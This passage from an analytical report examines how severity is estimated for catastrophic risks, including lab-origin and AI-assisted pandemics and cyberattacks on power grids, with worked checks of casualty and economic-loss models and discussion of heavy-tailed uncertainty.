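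Gryphon presented its results to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the government on such research. The slides, in NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), include a finding that follows the same pattern as the distancing example. Making a strain more contagious had very little effect on modelled deaths if it already spread as well as past pandemic strains, unless communities could keep up their countermeasures.

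The slides also warn that nobody can convert a result in laboratory animals into an R0 for a human city. R0 depends on how people live and respond as well as on biology. Gryphon therefore ran its models over ranges of values and compared altered strains with natural ones. The comparison is more reliable than either death toll alone, since some errors in the model affect both tolls equally.

Later literature mainly cites Gryphon's absolute figures as a range of 4 million to 80 million deaths, for an outbreak that starts in a laboratory with a natural influenza strain. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) quotes that range alongside other researchers' suggestion that an altered pathogen could kill up to a billion people. As a rough check on the larger number, the final-size equation implies that a billion deaths would require a fatality rate of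 about 14%, assuming an R0 of 2.5 and no response.

### A guessed accident rate and an assumed fatality rate

Gryphon's estimate of how often accidents happen was much weaker than its model of their consequences. The firm knew of no infections in about 100 influenza laboratories over twenty years. It supposed that three might have gone unreported, and calculated from that guess that accidents could start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years. Two of its staff later explained in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) that the government had asked for an absolute measure of accident risk, but the firm could give only a relative one because data were missing. It had to borrow most of its human error rates from industries such as aerospace and nuclear power.

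Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, used the draft's numbers to work out expected deaths. He took ten laboratories working for ten years on a dangerous altered strain and found a chance of about 1.8 in 100,000 that they would start a pandemic. He put a pandemic's toll at 90 million, so the expected deaths come to about 1,640, or 16 for each laboratory each year. He argues that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 16 people a year. He also thinks Gryphon's method understates the likelihood fifty-fold, because one infected researcher can start a pandemic without a separate local outbreak first.

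Klotz reached the figure of 90 million deaths by assuming that a quarter of 7.3 billion people would catch the disease and that 5% of those would die, not by using an epidemic model. In the final-size equation, infecting a quarter of the population corresponds to a reproduction number (R0) of only about 1.15. An uncontrolled pandemic with an R0 of 2.5 and the same fatality rate would kill about 325 million. The 5% is a case fatality rate, but Klotz applies it to everyone infected, and he says that nobody knows the true rate for the altered strain. For the natural virus, the accepted figure was 60%, while some researchers put it at a small fraction of 1%. His severity estimate is therefore at least as uncertain as the likelihood, which is disputed by a factor of fifty.

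### How Gryphon handled malicious acts

Gryphon could not reliably estimate the rate of deliberate acts against a laboratory, and its summary gives no probability for them. Gryphon instead calculated how often such acts would have to happen to be as dangerous as accidents.

The team first listed plausible acts, using past incidents and the security measures at laboratories. It then matched each act to an accident that would start an outbreak in a similar way and reused the accident's modelled consequences. This is reasonable for a contagious disease, because how the first person was infected makes little difference once a local outbreak has begun.

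Setting the two risks equal gives

deliberate acts per year × chance that one starts an outbreak = accidental infections per year × chance that one starts an outbreak

The death toll appears on both sides of the comparison between deliberate acts and laboratory accidents, so it cancels out. Deliberately infecting a member of the public is much more likely to start an outbreak than accidentally infecting a laboratory worker, because laboratories monitor and isolate their staff. Deliberate acts could therefore be much rarer than accidents and still be as dangerous. According to the slides, one deliberate act every 50 to 200 years would be enough to match the danger from accidents.

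Readers can compare that frequency with their own beliefs about the threat, so Gryphon does not have to supply one. However, the frequency depends on the accident rate Gryphon assumed. If accidental infections were ten times rarer, the matching frequency would fall to one act every 500 to 2,000 years. Gryphon told the advisory board that, given how often such acts had happened in the past, security deserved as much consideration as accident prevention.

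The firm assessed the misuse of published research separately and qualitatively, by judging what was already public and which groups might have the ability and motive to use it.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year from accidents and deliberate misuse combined. They started with an annual accident risk of 0.002% to 0.1% for the United States, doubled it because they read Gryphon as having found misuse about as serious as accidents, and multiplied by four because they assumed that only a quarter of the research is American. The doubling goes further than the summary given to the board, which recommended equal attention to both risks and stated how often deliberate acts would have to occur for the risks to match, but did not estimate that they occur that often.

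### Millett and Snyder-Beattie on extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie ask whether preventing human extinction by biological weapons is worth the money. Extinction fixes the severity by definition. They count future generations as well as the living, and assume that a population of 10 billion would otherwise have survived on Earth for 1.6 million years, so the loss is about 10¹⁶ years of life. All their modelling goes into the likelihood, which they estimate in three ways.

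In an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Another estimate takes the annual pandemic risk derived from Gryphon and assumes that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction, a figure described in the original paper as "somewhat arbitrary". This gives a chance of extinction between 1.6 and 80 in a million per century.

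Millett and Snyder-Beattie's remaining estimate extrapolates from past attacks and wars. In a *power law*, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor, which is about three for terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. If that pattern continued at every scale, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. They assume one attack a year and suppose that a tenth of the attacks on that scale would lead to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of about 1.4 in 10,000 per century. The same method applied to wars gives about 0.5 in 10,000. The extrapolation goes many orders of magnitude beyond the deadliest recorded attack.

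The highest of these estimates is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie present them as first guesses, useful for comparing orders of magnitude. They calculate that a $250 billion programme that cut the risk by 1% would cost between 12.5 cents and $1,600 per year of life saved. But the assumed severity matters about as much as the likelihood does. When they discount future benefits by 1% to 5% a year, the value of preventing extinction falls by three to five orders of magnitude.

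None of the three methods simulates an epidemic that kills everyone, and the simple epidemic model cannot produce one. Even with an R0 of 4, about 2% of people, or some 160 million today, would never catch the disease and so would survive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge several obstacles to extinction, including remote populations and rare genetic resistance, but their case depends on the claim that these obstacles make extinction improbable rather than impossible.

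### Casualty figures in studies of AI

Studies of AI-enabled biological risk have also focused mostly on likelihood. Righetti, of the research organisation GovAI, multiplies six parameters to estimate the deaths from epidemics that lone attackers or very small groups might cause. Five concern likelihood, including the number of people with the necessary resources and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. The sixth is the number of deaths if an epidemic occurs, which Righetti estimates at 2.5 million, with a 90% credible interval from 100,000 to 10 million.

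That toll of 2.5 million deaths is an input to the model. It is about a thirtieth of the 73 million in the uncontrolled case above, so it is plausible only if the pathogen is fairly mild or the response contains most of the spread. With a fatality rate of 1%, for example, it would mean 3% of the world caught the disease.

In Righetti's main scenario, AI systems coach people in laboratory work and planning, and nobody adds further safeguards. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The death toll per epidemic is the same with and without AI, so expected deaths rise only because epidemics become more likely. Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, or roughly $8 million each. The toll per epidemic grows only in a more dangerous scenario, where AI also contributes to scientific discovery and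 expected deaths reach 50,000 a year.

The published figure is 2,000, although 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750. The published results are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, and the median of a product need not equal the product of the central estimates. The ranges are also lopsided. For the main AI scenario, the 90% interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year, and a simple average over the simulations would be well above the median of 14,000. The average is the appropriate figure for multiplying deaths by a dollar value.

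Six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasting) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. This shows that Righetti's judgement was not unusual, but it is still a comparison of one set of judgements with another.

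Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated epidemics and pandemics of respiratory disease and estimated that they will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. Righetti's 14,000 expected deaths a year are less than 1% of that. His death toll of 2.5 million is not comparable with their average, because his is for one epidemic and theirs covers all years, including the many with no pandemic.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, forecasts the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, but does not estimate how many people would die. An epidemic that killed 150,000 people would count the same as one that killed 150 million. The specialists' median forecast was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with more capable language models. Multiplying these probabilities by the researchers' cut-off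 of 100,000 deaths gives only a minimum for expected deaths, which is 300 a year in the first case and 1,500 in the second.

These probabilities are close to Righetti's, but his are only for small-scale attackers, while the survey's cover human-caused epidemics generally. The two studies are also not fully independent, because the Institute helped Righetti run a forecasting survey.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's later exercise, on the laboratory trial, participants expected that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that language models made people five times as successful. The doubling is the forecasters' opinion about what would follow from a gain that the trial can measure.

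The specialists surveyed gave a 1.5% annual probability for any epidemic above 100,000 deaths, and most of that probability may belong to outbreaks far smaller than the 80 million deaths at the top of Gryphon's range. Multiplying the two figures gives 1.2 million expected deaths a year, 800 times the minimum, but neither source supports that estimate. To combine the two sources properly, an analyst would need the specialists' probabilities for several sizes of epidemic, such as more than 1 million, 10 million and 100 million deaths.

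## Modelling economic loss from an attack on infrastructure

Most of the economic damage from an attack on a power grid falls on people who were not attacked directly. Shops close, factories stop, and firms elsewhere lose suppliers and customers. Analysts estimate the loss in three main ways. The simplest is to put a price on the service that customers do not receive. Another is to use an input-output model to estimate how the loss spreads from one industry to others. Insurers build whole scenarios, which can also include a recovery schedule and the resulting insurance claims.

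### The value of lost load

For a power cut, the simplest calculation is

loss = power cut off × duration × value of lost load

The *value of lost load* is what customers lose for each kilowatt-hour they do not receive. As an invented example, suppose an attack cuts off 2 million kilowatts for 48 hours and the value of lost load is $10 per kilowatt-hour. Customers go without 96 million kilowatt-hours and lose $960 million.

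In *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), the insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies apply a fuller version to a hypothetical cyberattack that blacks out the north-eastern United States. Power returns gradually, so the Cambridge researchers add up the share of the region without power on each day. In the mildest of their three scenarios, the total is 3.8 "outage-days", meaning the region loses as much electricity as if everyone had been cut off for 3.8 days. They then value the lost electricity separately for households and for each of 15 industries. Multiplying the quantities of electricity lost by these values gives the direct losses in the last column.

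| Version | Outage-days | Electricity not delivered | Direct loss to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 3.8 | 9.9 billion kWh | $61 billion |
| Middle | 8.1 | 21 billion kWh | $130 billion |
| Most extreme | 13.8 | 36 billion kWh | $223 billion |

In the mildest version, electricity companies lose only about $1.15 billion of sales, so an estimate based on those sales alone would miss nearly all of the loss. Commercial customers pay about 16 cents for a kilowatt-hour, but shops and wholesalers lose $37 for each one that isn't delivered. Shops and wholesalers use 4% of the region's electricity but account for almost a quarter of the $61 billion.

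The researchers took their values, including the $37, from a survey of 267 Austrian business locations because they knew of no American study with as much detail and expected the differences between industries to be similar in the two countries. The values only cover outages of up to 48 hours. For shops and wholesalers, the average loss per kilowatt-hour falls from $81 in a four-hour outage to $37 in a two-day one. The researchers expect it to keep falling, so they treat the 48-hour value as a worst case for longer outages. But the value for households rises over the same period, from $1.70 to $2.21, and business losses may not keep falling after a week, when stock has spoiled and some firms have run out of cash. The calculation is therefore least reliable for long blackouts, which matter most.

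The table assumes average demand. If demand stayed at its highest hourly level throughout the outage, the missing electricity would nearly double, although the researchers call that assumption unreasonable for a blackout lasting days.

Even a good average value can be wrong for a particular place. The appendix cites a two-month blackout in central Auckland in 1998, which cost $56 million, and a two-minute outage in Taiwan the year before, which cost $11 million, largely because of one plastics factory.

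Some published studies report the number of people affected, which is only one input to an estimate of economic loss. UK Construction Media's *Power outage trivial compared to directed cyberattack* describes Edward Oughton's research on London's electricity networks and his warning that a cyberattack could disrupt 1.5 million people or more. The article compares this with an accidental power cut that affected about a million people in England and Wales for two hours. If the London outage affected 1.5 million people for a day, it would affect 1.5 times as many people as the power cut but cause 18 times as many person-hours without power.

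### How losses spread between industries

A car factory with its own generator may still have to close because a supplier has none. The trade records that economists use to follow such losses are called input-output tables. The inoperability model adapts these tables to failures. An industry's *inoperability*, q, is the share of its normal output that it cannot produce. For all industries together,

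q = A\*q + c\*

Here c\* is the share of output that each industry loses directly from the attack, and A\* is a table showing how much of a loss in one industry passes to another. q appears on both sides because every loss causes further losses. Solving for q gives q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*, where I is the identity matrix.

Take an invented economy with two sectors. An attack halves the output of sector 1. Sector 1 also loses 0.3 of any loss in sector 2, and sector 2 loses 0.2 of any loss in sector 1:

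q₁ = 0.3q₂ + 0.5

q₂ = 0.2q₁

The 50% loss in sector 1 reduces sector 2's output by 10%. That reduces sector 1's output by another 3% of its normal level, which reduces sector 2's by another 0.6%, and so on, with each round smaller than the last. The total losses converge to about 53% of normal output in sector 1 and 11% in sector 2. If sector 1 normally produces $1 billion a day and sector 2 produces $10 billion, the combined loss is about $1.6 billion a day. Only $0.5 billion of this is direct, and two-thirds of the total falls on sector 2, which was not attacked.

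The total loss depends heavily on the number that links the large sector to the small one. It would be about $1.0 billion a day if sector 2 lost 0.1 of any loss in sector 1, and $2.8 billion a day if it lost 0.4.

Trade records are an imperfect source for these numbers. Electricity may be 2% of a factory's costs, but the factory stops without it, so a model that measures dependence by spending can understate the loss. The basic model can also overstate the loss, because it ignores that firms can run on stocks for a few days, switch suppliers, or work overtime later to catch up. It also gives the same loss every day, whereas real losses may start small and grow as stocks run out.

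Adding up lost output across industries counts some losses twice, because the value of a tyre is included in both the tyre maker's output and the carmaker's. To compare the total loss with national income, the analyst should count only the lost value that each industry would have added.

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews work from 2018 in which the research organisation RAND applied a similar approach to cyberattacks on all industries. Two of RAND's models estimate the value that attacks could destroy in each sector, then add the effects on other sectors. One gives $275 billion in direct losses and $799 billion in total, and the other gives $3.2 trillion and $10.1 trillion. The total is roughly three times the direct loss in both, but this is little evidence that three is the right multiple, because the models share a framework.

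The two estimates differ in how much property they treat as exposed. The smaller relies on a study of about 50 Dutch companies. The larger counts every asset, which RAND notes includes even a cornfield. Both estimate only severity, meaning what the world would lose if attacks succeeded against everything exposed. Lukosiute and colleagues have very low confidence in them as measures of actual losses, which RAND did not set out to estimate.

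### Insurers' scenarios

*Business Blackout* (2015), the main report on the north-eastern blackout scenario, shows how an insurer estimates such losses. In the scenario, an attack cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. Water pumps fail, ports close, transport is disrupted, and deaths rise as health and safety systems fail. Lloyd's (2015) puts the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. The estimate includes indirect losses through value chains (Canadian Underwriter, 2015).

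The $243 billion is four times the $61 billion of direct losses in the mildest version, so most of it depends on assumptions about what happens beyond the customers who lose power. The appendix gives the region's annual output as $4.97 trillion, or about $13.6 billion a day. If the region had produced nothing for 3.8 days, it would have lost about $51 billion. A loss nearly five times as large is possible only if much of the harm falls outside the region, continues after power returns, or consists of something other than lost output, such as damaged equipment. Anyone who relies on the $243 billion should therefore check the assumptions about indirect losses before the engineering ones.

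A more recent estimate is much lower for a blackout of the same size. In July 2026, GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimated that an attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage, or about $140 per person per day. The mildest Lloyd's version works out at about $690 per person per day, and at that rate GovAI's blackout would cost nearly $500 billion. Direct losses in that Lloyd's version are about $170 per person per day, which is close to GovAI's figure. The fivefold gap between the totals gives a fair idea of how far two careful estimates can differ for the same event.

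Fortune (2015) reports that Lloyd's gave its scenario a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200, which corresponds to a chance of about 0.5% a year. The appendix also analyses 1,102 power outages in the United States from 2002 to 2014 and estimates that a 1-in-200 outage would last 37 days. The data have problems. One entry has a thunderstorm cutting off 330 gigawatts in a region that, together with its neighbour, has a peak demand of about 190 gigawatts. The figure was presumably entered in the wrong unit. Even an accurate record of storms and equipment failures would be of little use for estimating how often attackers succeed.

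Insurers would pay only a small part of the economic loss. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies (2015) estimates an insured loss of $71.1 billion in the most extreme version of its scenario, about 7% of the total. The Treasury's Ashburn exercise, which counts only insured losses, could therefore leave out most of the economic loss from such an attack.

The Cambridge centre has also modelled an attack on the British grid. eWeek reports that even in the best case, between 9 and 13 million people lose power and full restoration takes between three weeks and three months. The attack disrupts 800,000 train journeys and 150,000 air passengers' trips a day. These counts are more useful to a transport planner than a single sum of money, but an analyst would have to put a monetary value on the disrupted journeys before adding them to other losses.

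In 2023 Lloyd's published a scenario for an attack on a payments system. Longterm Wiki lists the press release, whose headline puts the exposure of the global economy at $3.5 trillion. That is three or four times the total for the worst blackout in *Business Blackout*, but the blackout total covers only the United States, so the ratio doesn't show how much worse a payments failure would be.

### Losses from real events

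No cyberattack has been nearly as damaging as these scenarios. GovAI describes its $100 billion blackout as four orders of magnitude more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The most damaging cyberattacks so far were probably NotPetya and WannaCry, two computer worms that spread from machine to machine and damaged data in 2017. Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that NotPetya cost about $10 billion and WannaCry about $1 billion. The total for the mildest *Business Blackout* scenario is 24 times the NotPetya estimate.

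Estimates of past losses are uncertain. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a high-end figure of $10 billion for WannaCry, ten times the estimate by Halstead and Righetti, even though those two worked on both reports. If a scenario model reproduced one of these figures exactly, that would be weak evidence of its accuracy.

The record may also reflect good luck. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two worms could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. This figure is also modelled, but they reached it by changing a few details of real attacks, so a reader can dispute each change.

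The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, caused accidentally by a faulty update from the security company, grounded flights, forced hospitals to cancel operations and stopped banks from processing transactions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the damage at more than $5 billion. The $12.9 billion of cyber claims in the Treasury's Ashburn scenario therefore seems a reasonable order of magnitude, since the cloud failure in that scenario takes a week to repair. The comparison is loose because the Ashburn figure covers only insured losses.

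Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre assesses individual cyber events, including the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, and rates them on a scale of severity alone. The scale can leave out likelihood because the events have already happened. An assessment of an attack on a carmaker is also useful for testing input-output models, because a carmaker has many suppliers whose lost sales the models are meant to predict.

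Real events are most useful for checking parts of a model, such as how quickly firms restore their systems or how much their suppliers lose. They cannot confirm a modelled total a hundred times larger than the losses they caused. They also go out of date. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017.

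### The annual cost of cybercrime

To estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime as a whole, an analyst needs to know the annual loss without AI. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 estimates, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Their own estimate is $500 billion a year, which Anterola and colleagues use as an anchor. It consists of about $200 billion stolen from individuals, $200 billion for thefts from businesses and the cost of responding to attacks combined, and $100 billion spent on defence.

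The business estimate starts from a British government survey, which found that 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the previous year. Of those, 16% suffered a negative outcome, and the worst incident cost the affected firms £8,260 on average. This averages about $726 per business across all businesses. Lukosiute and colleagues triple that figure to allow for other incidents in the same year, then scale it up to 1.4 million British businesses, the public sector and the world economy.

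The tripling is a judgement, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If each firm's worst incident were its only cost, the same calculation would give about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks an affected business experiences in a year cost as much as the worst one, it would give $1.2 trillion, above the $1 trillion top of Lukosiute and colleagues' 90% interval for all cybercrime. They think the truth is closer to the lower figure, because the worst incident probably accounts for much of a firm's annual loss. They also warn that fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees supplied cost data, so a single very large employer could change the average.

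The other components are even rougher estimates. The figure for losses to individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, scaled up to the whole world. The defence figure is half of global spending on cybersecurity, on the assumption that firms spend the other half responding to incidents.

Other sources do not narrow the range much. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI. Assuming losses elsewhere are in proportion to national income, the worldwide total would be about $630 billion if victims report only a tenth of crimes, and $70 billion if they report 90%. NIST, the US standards institute, gives a high estimate of $770 billion for American industry alone. *'What a fool I was'* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) cites $15.9 billion in reported scam losses and analysts' estimates of more than $500 billion a year, about thirty times as much.

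The $500 billion baseline also leaves out business interruption, stolen intellectual property and lost trust in online services. Interruption is the main loss in a blackout, so the baseline is unsuitable for judging how severe an infrastructure attack would be. It is meant for gauging increases in ordinary crime. If AI raised cybercrime by 20%, the extra loss would be about $100 billion a year, as much as in GovAI's blackout scenario but spread over millions of victims. Lukosiute and colleagues add that the data are too poor to detect such an increase directly.

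### What the AI models add

An outage model assumes a fixed target, but AI might help attackers reach larger, richer or better-defended victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* calls this "target uplift" and separates it from increases in the number of attacks and in their chance of success. Its nine models estimate expected economic damage per year, which combines likelihood and severity. In seven of them, the AI systems available at the time raised expected damage compared with no AI.

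For one of the models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI in two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, including the damage from each attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one, while a dollar loss has no such limit. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to treat severity as settled. The project also used language models to simulate experts, which often gave lower estimates of AI's effect on quantities than the human experts did.

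Halstead and Righetti's study of worms combines a loss model with a survey. In each round of the survey, they asked 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and superforecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop the rare software exploits that the most damaging worms need. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The respondents gave these estimates before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now think the group's forecasts of when AI would reach this level were too late. Reaching it earlier affects the likelihood of an attack more than the damage from each worm, which still depends on how many machines the worm reaches and how long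 their owners take to restore them.

GovAI's study of the grid finds that the main obstacle to an attack that causes $100 billion of damage is coordinating operations against dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than any single technical skill. GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion of damage qualitatively easier, and suggests that this smaller figure may be more useful for setting limits on AI models. At GovAI's ratio of damage to person-days without power, a $10 billion attack would still black out about 10 million people for a week.

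## How uncertain the severity estimate is

Even for a fixed scenario, estimates of harm can differ widely, as the fivefold gap between two estimates of the cost of a blackout shows. An analyst can be wrong about the numbers that go into a model (*input uncertainty*), the equations that convert them into estimates of deaths or dollars (*structural uncertainty*), or what people and governments will do once the event begins (*behavioural uncertainty*). These are worth distinguishing because running one model many times with different inputs doesn't test its equations.

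### Inputs, structure and behaviour

The fatality rate is often the most uncertain input in a pandemic model, as it was in Klotz's calculation. The length of the outage is a major uncertain input in a blackout model. In the Lloyd's scenario, the longest version of the outage costs customers more than three times as much as the shortest.

For an example of structural uncertainty, take the susceptible-infected-recovered model, which treats everyone as equally easy to infect. Suppose instead that susceptibility follows an exponential distribution, in which most people are below average and a few are far above it. The disease infects the most susceptible people early and then spreads less easily among the rest. If everyone is still equally infectious once ill, the final-size equation becomes

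z = 1 − 1/(1 + R0·z)

and its solution is z = 1 − 1/R0. With an R0 of 2.5, 60% of people catch the disease instead of 89%. At a 1% fatality rate, deaths fall from 73 million to 49 million, although R0 and the fatality rate are the same.

The basic input-output model has a similar weakness, because it ignores firms' stocks of goods. In the invented two-sector economy, $0.5 billion of the $1.6 billion daily loss was direct. If firms hold three days of stock, they avoid the indirect losses for three days, so a four-day outage costs $3.1 billion instead of $6.4 billion. For a thirty-day outage, the stocks reduce the total by only about 7%, so including them in the model matters much more for short outages.

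People's behaviour can change the result just as much. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) cites modelling which suggests that COVID-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries if it had spread unchecked. After an attack on a grid, operators might disconnect undamaged equipment while they check it for the same malware. In the earlier invented example of a 48-hour power cut, disconnecting another 2 million kilowatts for a day would add $480 million to the $960 million loss. But operators could also lower the loss by sending the remaining power to the customers who need it most.

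A severity estimate can change how people behave. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) cite Anthony Fauci, the American health official, who warned in June 2020 that COVID-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day. They argue that people should read this as a warning about what could happen without action, and not judge it by whether it came true. An estimate that prompts a strong response may look too high afterwards even if it was right about what would have happened without that response.

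### CovidSim

CovidSim is a computer simulation of COVID-19 from Imperial College London. It represents individual people who meet in homes, schools, universities and workplaces. In March 2020 its results helped persuade the British government to try to suppress the virus.

The model has 940 input parameters. Researchers later narrowed these to 19 influential ones, gave each a plausible range, and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios included closing schools, isolating cases, quarantining households and social distancing. School closures and distancing began when intensive care units admitted 60 new patients in a week in the stricter scenario and 400 in the looser one, which also had a slightly higher R0.

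The researchers measured the spread of each quantity as its standard deviation divided by its mean. The spread averaged about 20% for the inputs, but for the output it was about 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one, so the model amplified the uncertainty by factors of about three and two. Imperial's original report had predicted 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The mean across the new runs was almost double that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many deaths.

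A threefold amplification is not in itself a sign of a bad model. Multiplying 19 independent inputs, each with a spread of 20%, would amplify the spread about fivefold. The amplification also depends on the input ranges, which the researchers chose partly by judgement.

Three inputs accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in the stricter scenario and two-thirds in the looser one. These were the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before cases began to isolate. The last two concern the response to the disease, so much of the uncertainty was about how people would behave, even though it entered the model as uncertainty about inputs.

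Neither scenario's range matched the number of people who died in Britain, and the stricter scenario clearly predicted too few deaths. Imperial's modellers had not claimed that their settings would match later deaths. But the mismatch shows that an analyst can vary the inputs thousands of times and still get a range that is too narrow, because every run uses the same equations and policy assumptions.

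### How uncertainty compounds

Severity models often multiply several uncertain factors. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst multiplies three independent factors and is 90% sure that each lies between a tenth of its median and ten times its median. Each factor follows a *lognormal* distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve.

If the three factors are independent and each has a 90% interval extending tenfold either way, the 90% interval for their product runs from about 1/54 of the median to 54 times the median, so the top is about 2,900 times the bottom. This is narrower than the 1,000-fold range either way that comes from multiplying the three extremes together, because independent factors are unlikely all to be extreme in the same direction at once. On a logarithmic scale, the combined width is the square root of the sum of the squared widths, so three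 intervals of one order of magnitude each way give √3, or about 1.73, orders of magnitude each way.

If the median is 100,000 deaths, the possible summaries are:

| Summary | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1,900 |
| Median | 100,000 |
| Mean | 1.9 million |
| 95th percentile | 5.4 million |
| 99th percentile | 28 million |

The mean is about 19 times the median because a few enormous outcomes pull it up. About 89% of outcomes fall below the mean, and the worst 1% account for more than half of it. Taleb and colleagues give a similar lognormal example, in which 85% of outcomes fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of the mean.

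An analyst could therefore correctly report the severity as 100,000 deaths (the median), 1.9 million (the mean) or 5.4 million (the 95th percentile). The median describes a middling outcome, while multiplying the mean by a likelihood gives expected deaths. A planner deciding how much emergency capacity to build might prefer the 95th percentile. A severity figure can easily mislead readers if the analyst doesn't specify which of these it is.

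The result also depends on the factors being independent. If all three always rose and fell together, the 90% interval would span a factor of a million. Some of them might well rise together in a pandemic, since a higher R0 can also raise the fatality rate.

Errors in a growth rate also raise the average outcome. If cases grow at a continuous rate of 10% a day for 60 days, they multiply about 400 times. At 8% they multiply about 120 times, and at 12% about 1,340 times. If 8% and 12% are equally likely, the average is about 730 times, even though the average growth rate is still 10%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that errors in growth rates, on balance, raise expected casualties.

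### Heavy tails in past epidemics

The lognormal distribution in this example has a *heavy tail*, so rare, very large values account for much of the average. A power law's tail can be even heavier. If each tenfold increase in size makes an event at most ten times rarer, each tenfold range of sizes adds at least as much to the average as the range before it, so the average is infinite.

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, argue that deaths in epidemics follow a power law of this kind. They collected 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The mean death toll was 4.9 million and the median was 76,000. Among epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, they estimated a tail parameter of 1.62, which implies that an epidemic ten times as large is only about four times rarer. Any value above 1 implies an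 infinite mean, but the standard error was 0.52, so the estimate is only about 1.2 standard errors above 1.

An epidemic can't kill more people than there are, so the true average death toll must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb account for this by stretching the scale of deaths so that the world's population corresponds to infinity, fitting the tail on that scale, and then converting back. For epidemics above the 200,000-death threshold, this gives an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. They conclude that planners should not base precautions on the average output of epidemic models such as the susceptible-infected-recovered model.

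Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found that a lognormal distribution fits at least as well and covers all 72 epidemics, while the power law fits only the 43 largest. For the 21 largest, a statistical test favoured the simpler power law. But the test also favoured the power law when Corral ran it on data simulated from a lognormal distribution, so this result cannot show which distribution is correct.

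The choice of distribution greatly affects expected severity. Corral calculates how many deaths to expect from an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The 18 such epidemics on record killed an average of 21 million people. The fitted lognormal gives an expected 109 million deaths, and the fitted power law gives infinity. Corral presents the calculation as a mathematical exercise and warns that the answer may depend more on the assumed distribution than on the data.

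Putting a maximum on the power law makes the average finite, but the average then depends on the maximum. For example, applying Cirillo and Taleb's tail parameter directly to epidemics with more than a million deaths gives an average of about 49 million deaths if the maximum is 8.2 billion, and about 20 million if it is 820 million. The deadliest epidemic in the record, the Black Death, killed about 138 million people, which is below both maximums, so the record is little help in choosing between them.

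The historical record is also incomplete. Between 735 and 1485 it contains only the Black Death, and it omits ten Spanish epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that Corral names. Marani and colleagues compiled a separate dataset of 182 epidemics of known size and duration between 1600 and 1945. They measured *intensity*, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and also found a power-law tail, in which an epidemic ten times as intense is about five times rarer. This is evidence that the tail is heavy, but a good power-law fit doesn't rule out a lognormal distribution.

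Corral himself thinks a power law is plausible in theory. A simple model of transmission produces a power law if societies respond to a growing epidemic until each case causes about one other. He also warns that the risks from a lognormal tail can be enormous, so the disagreement is about how heavy the tail is. None of these datasets includes a pandemic from a deliberately engineered pathogen, so they are evidence about such a pandemic only by analogy.

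### Weitzman's dismal theorem
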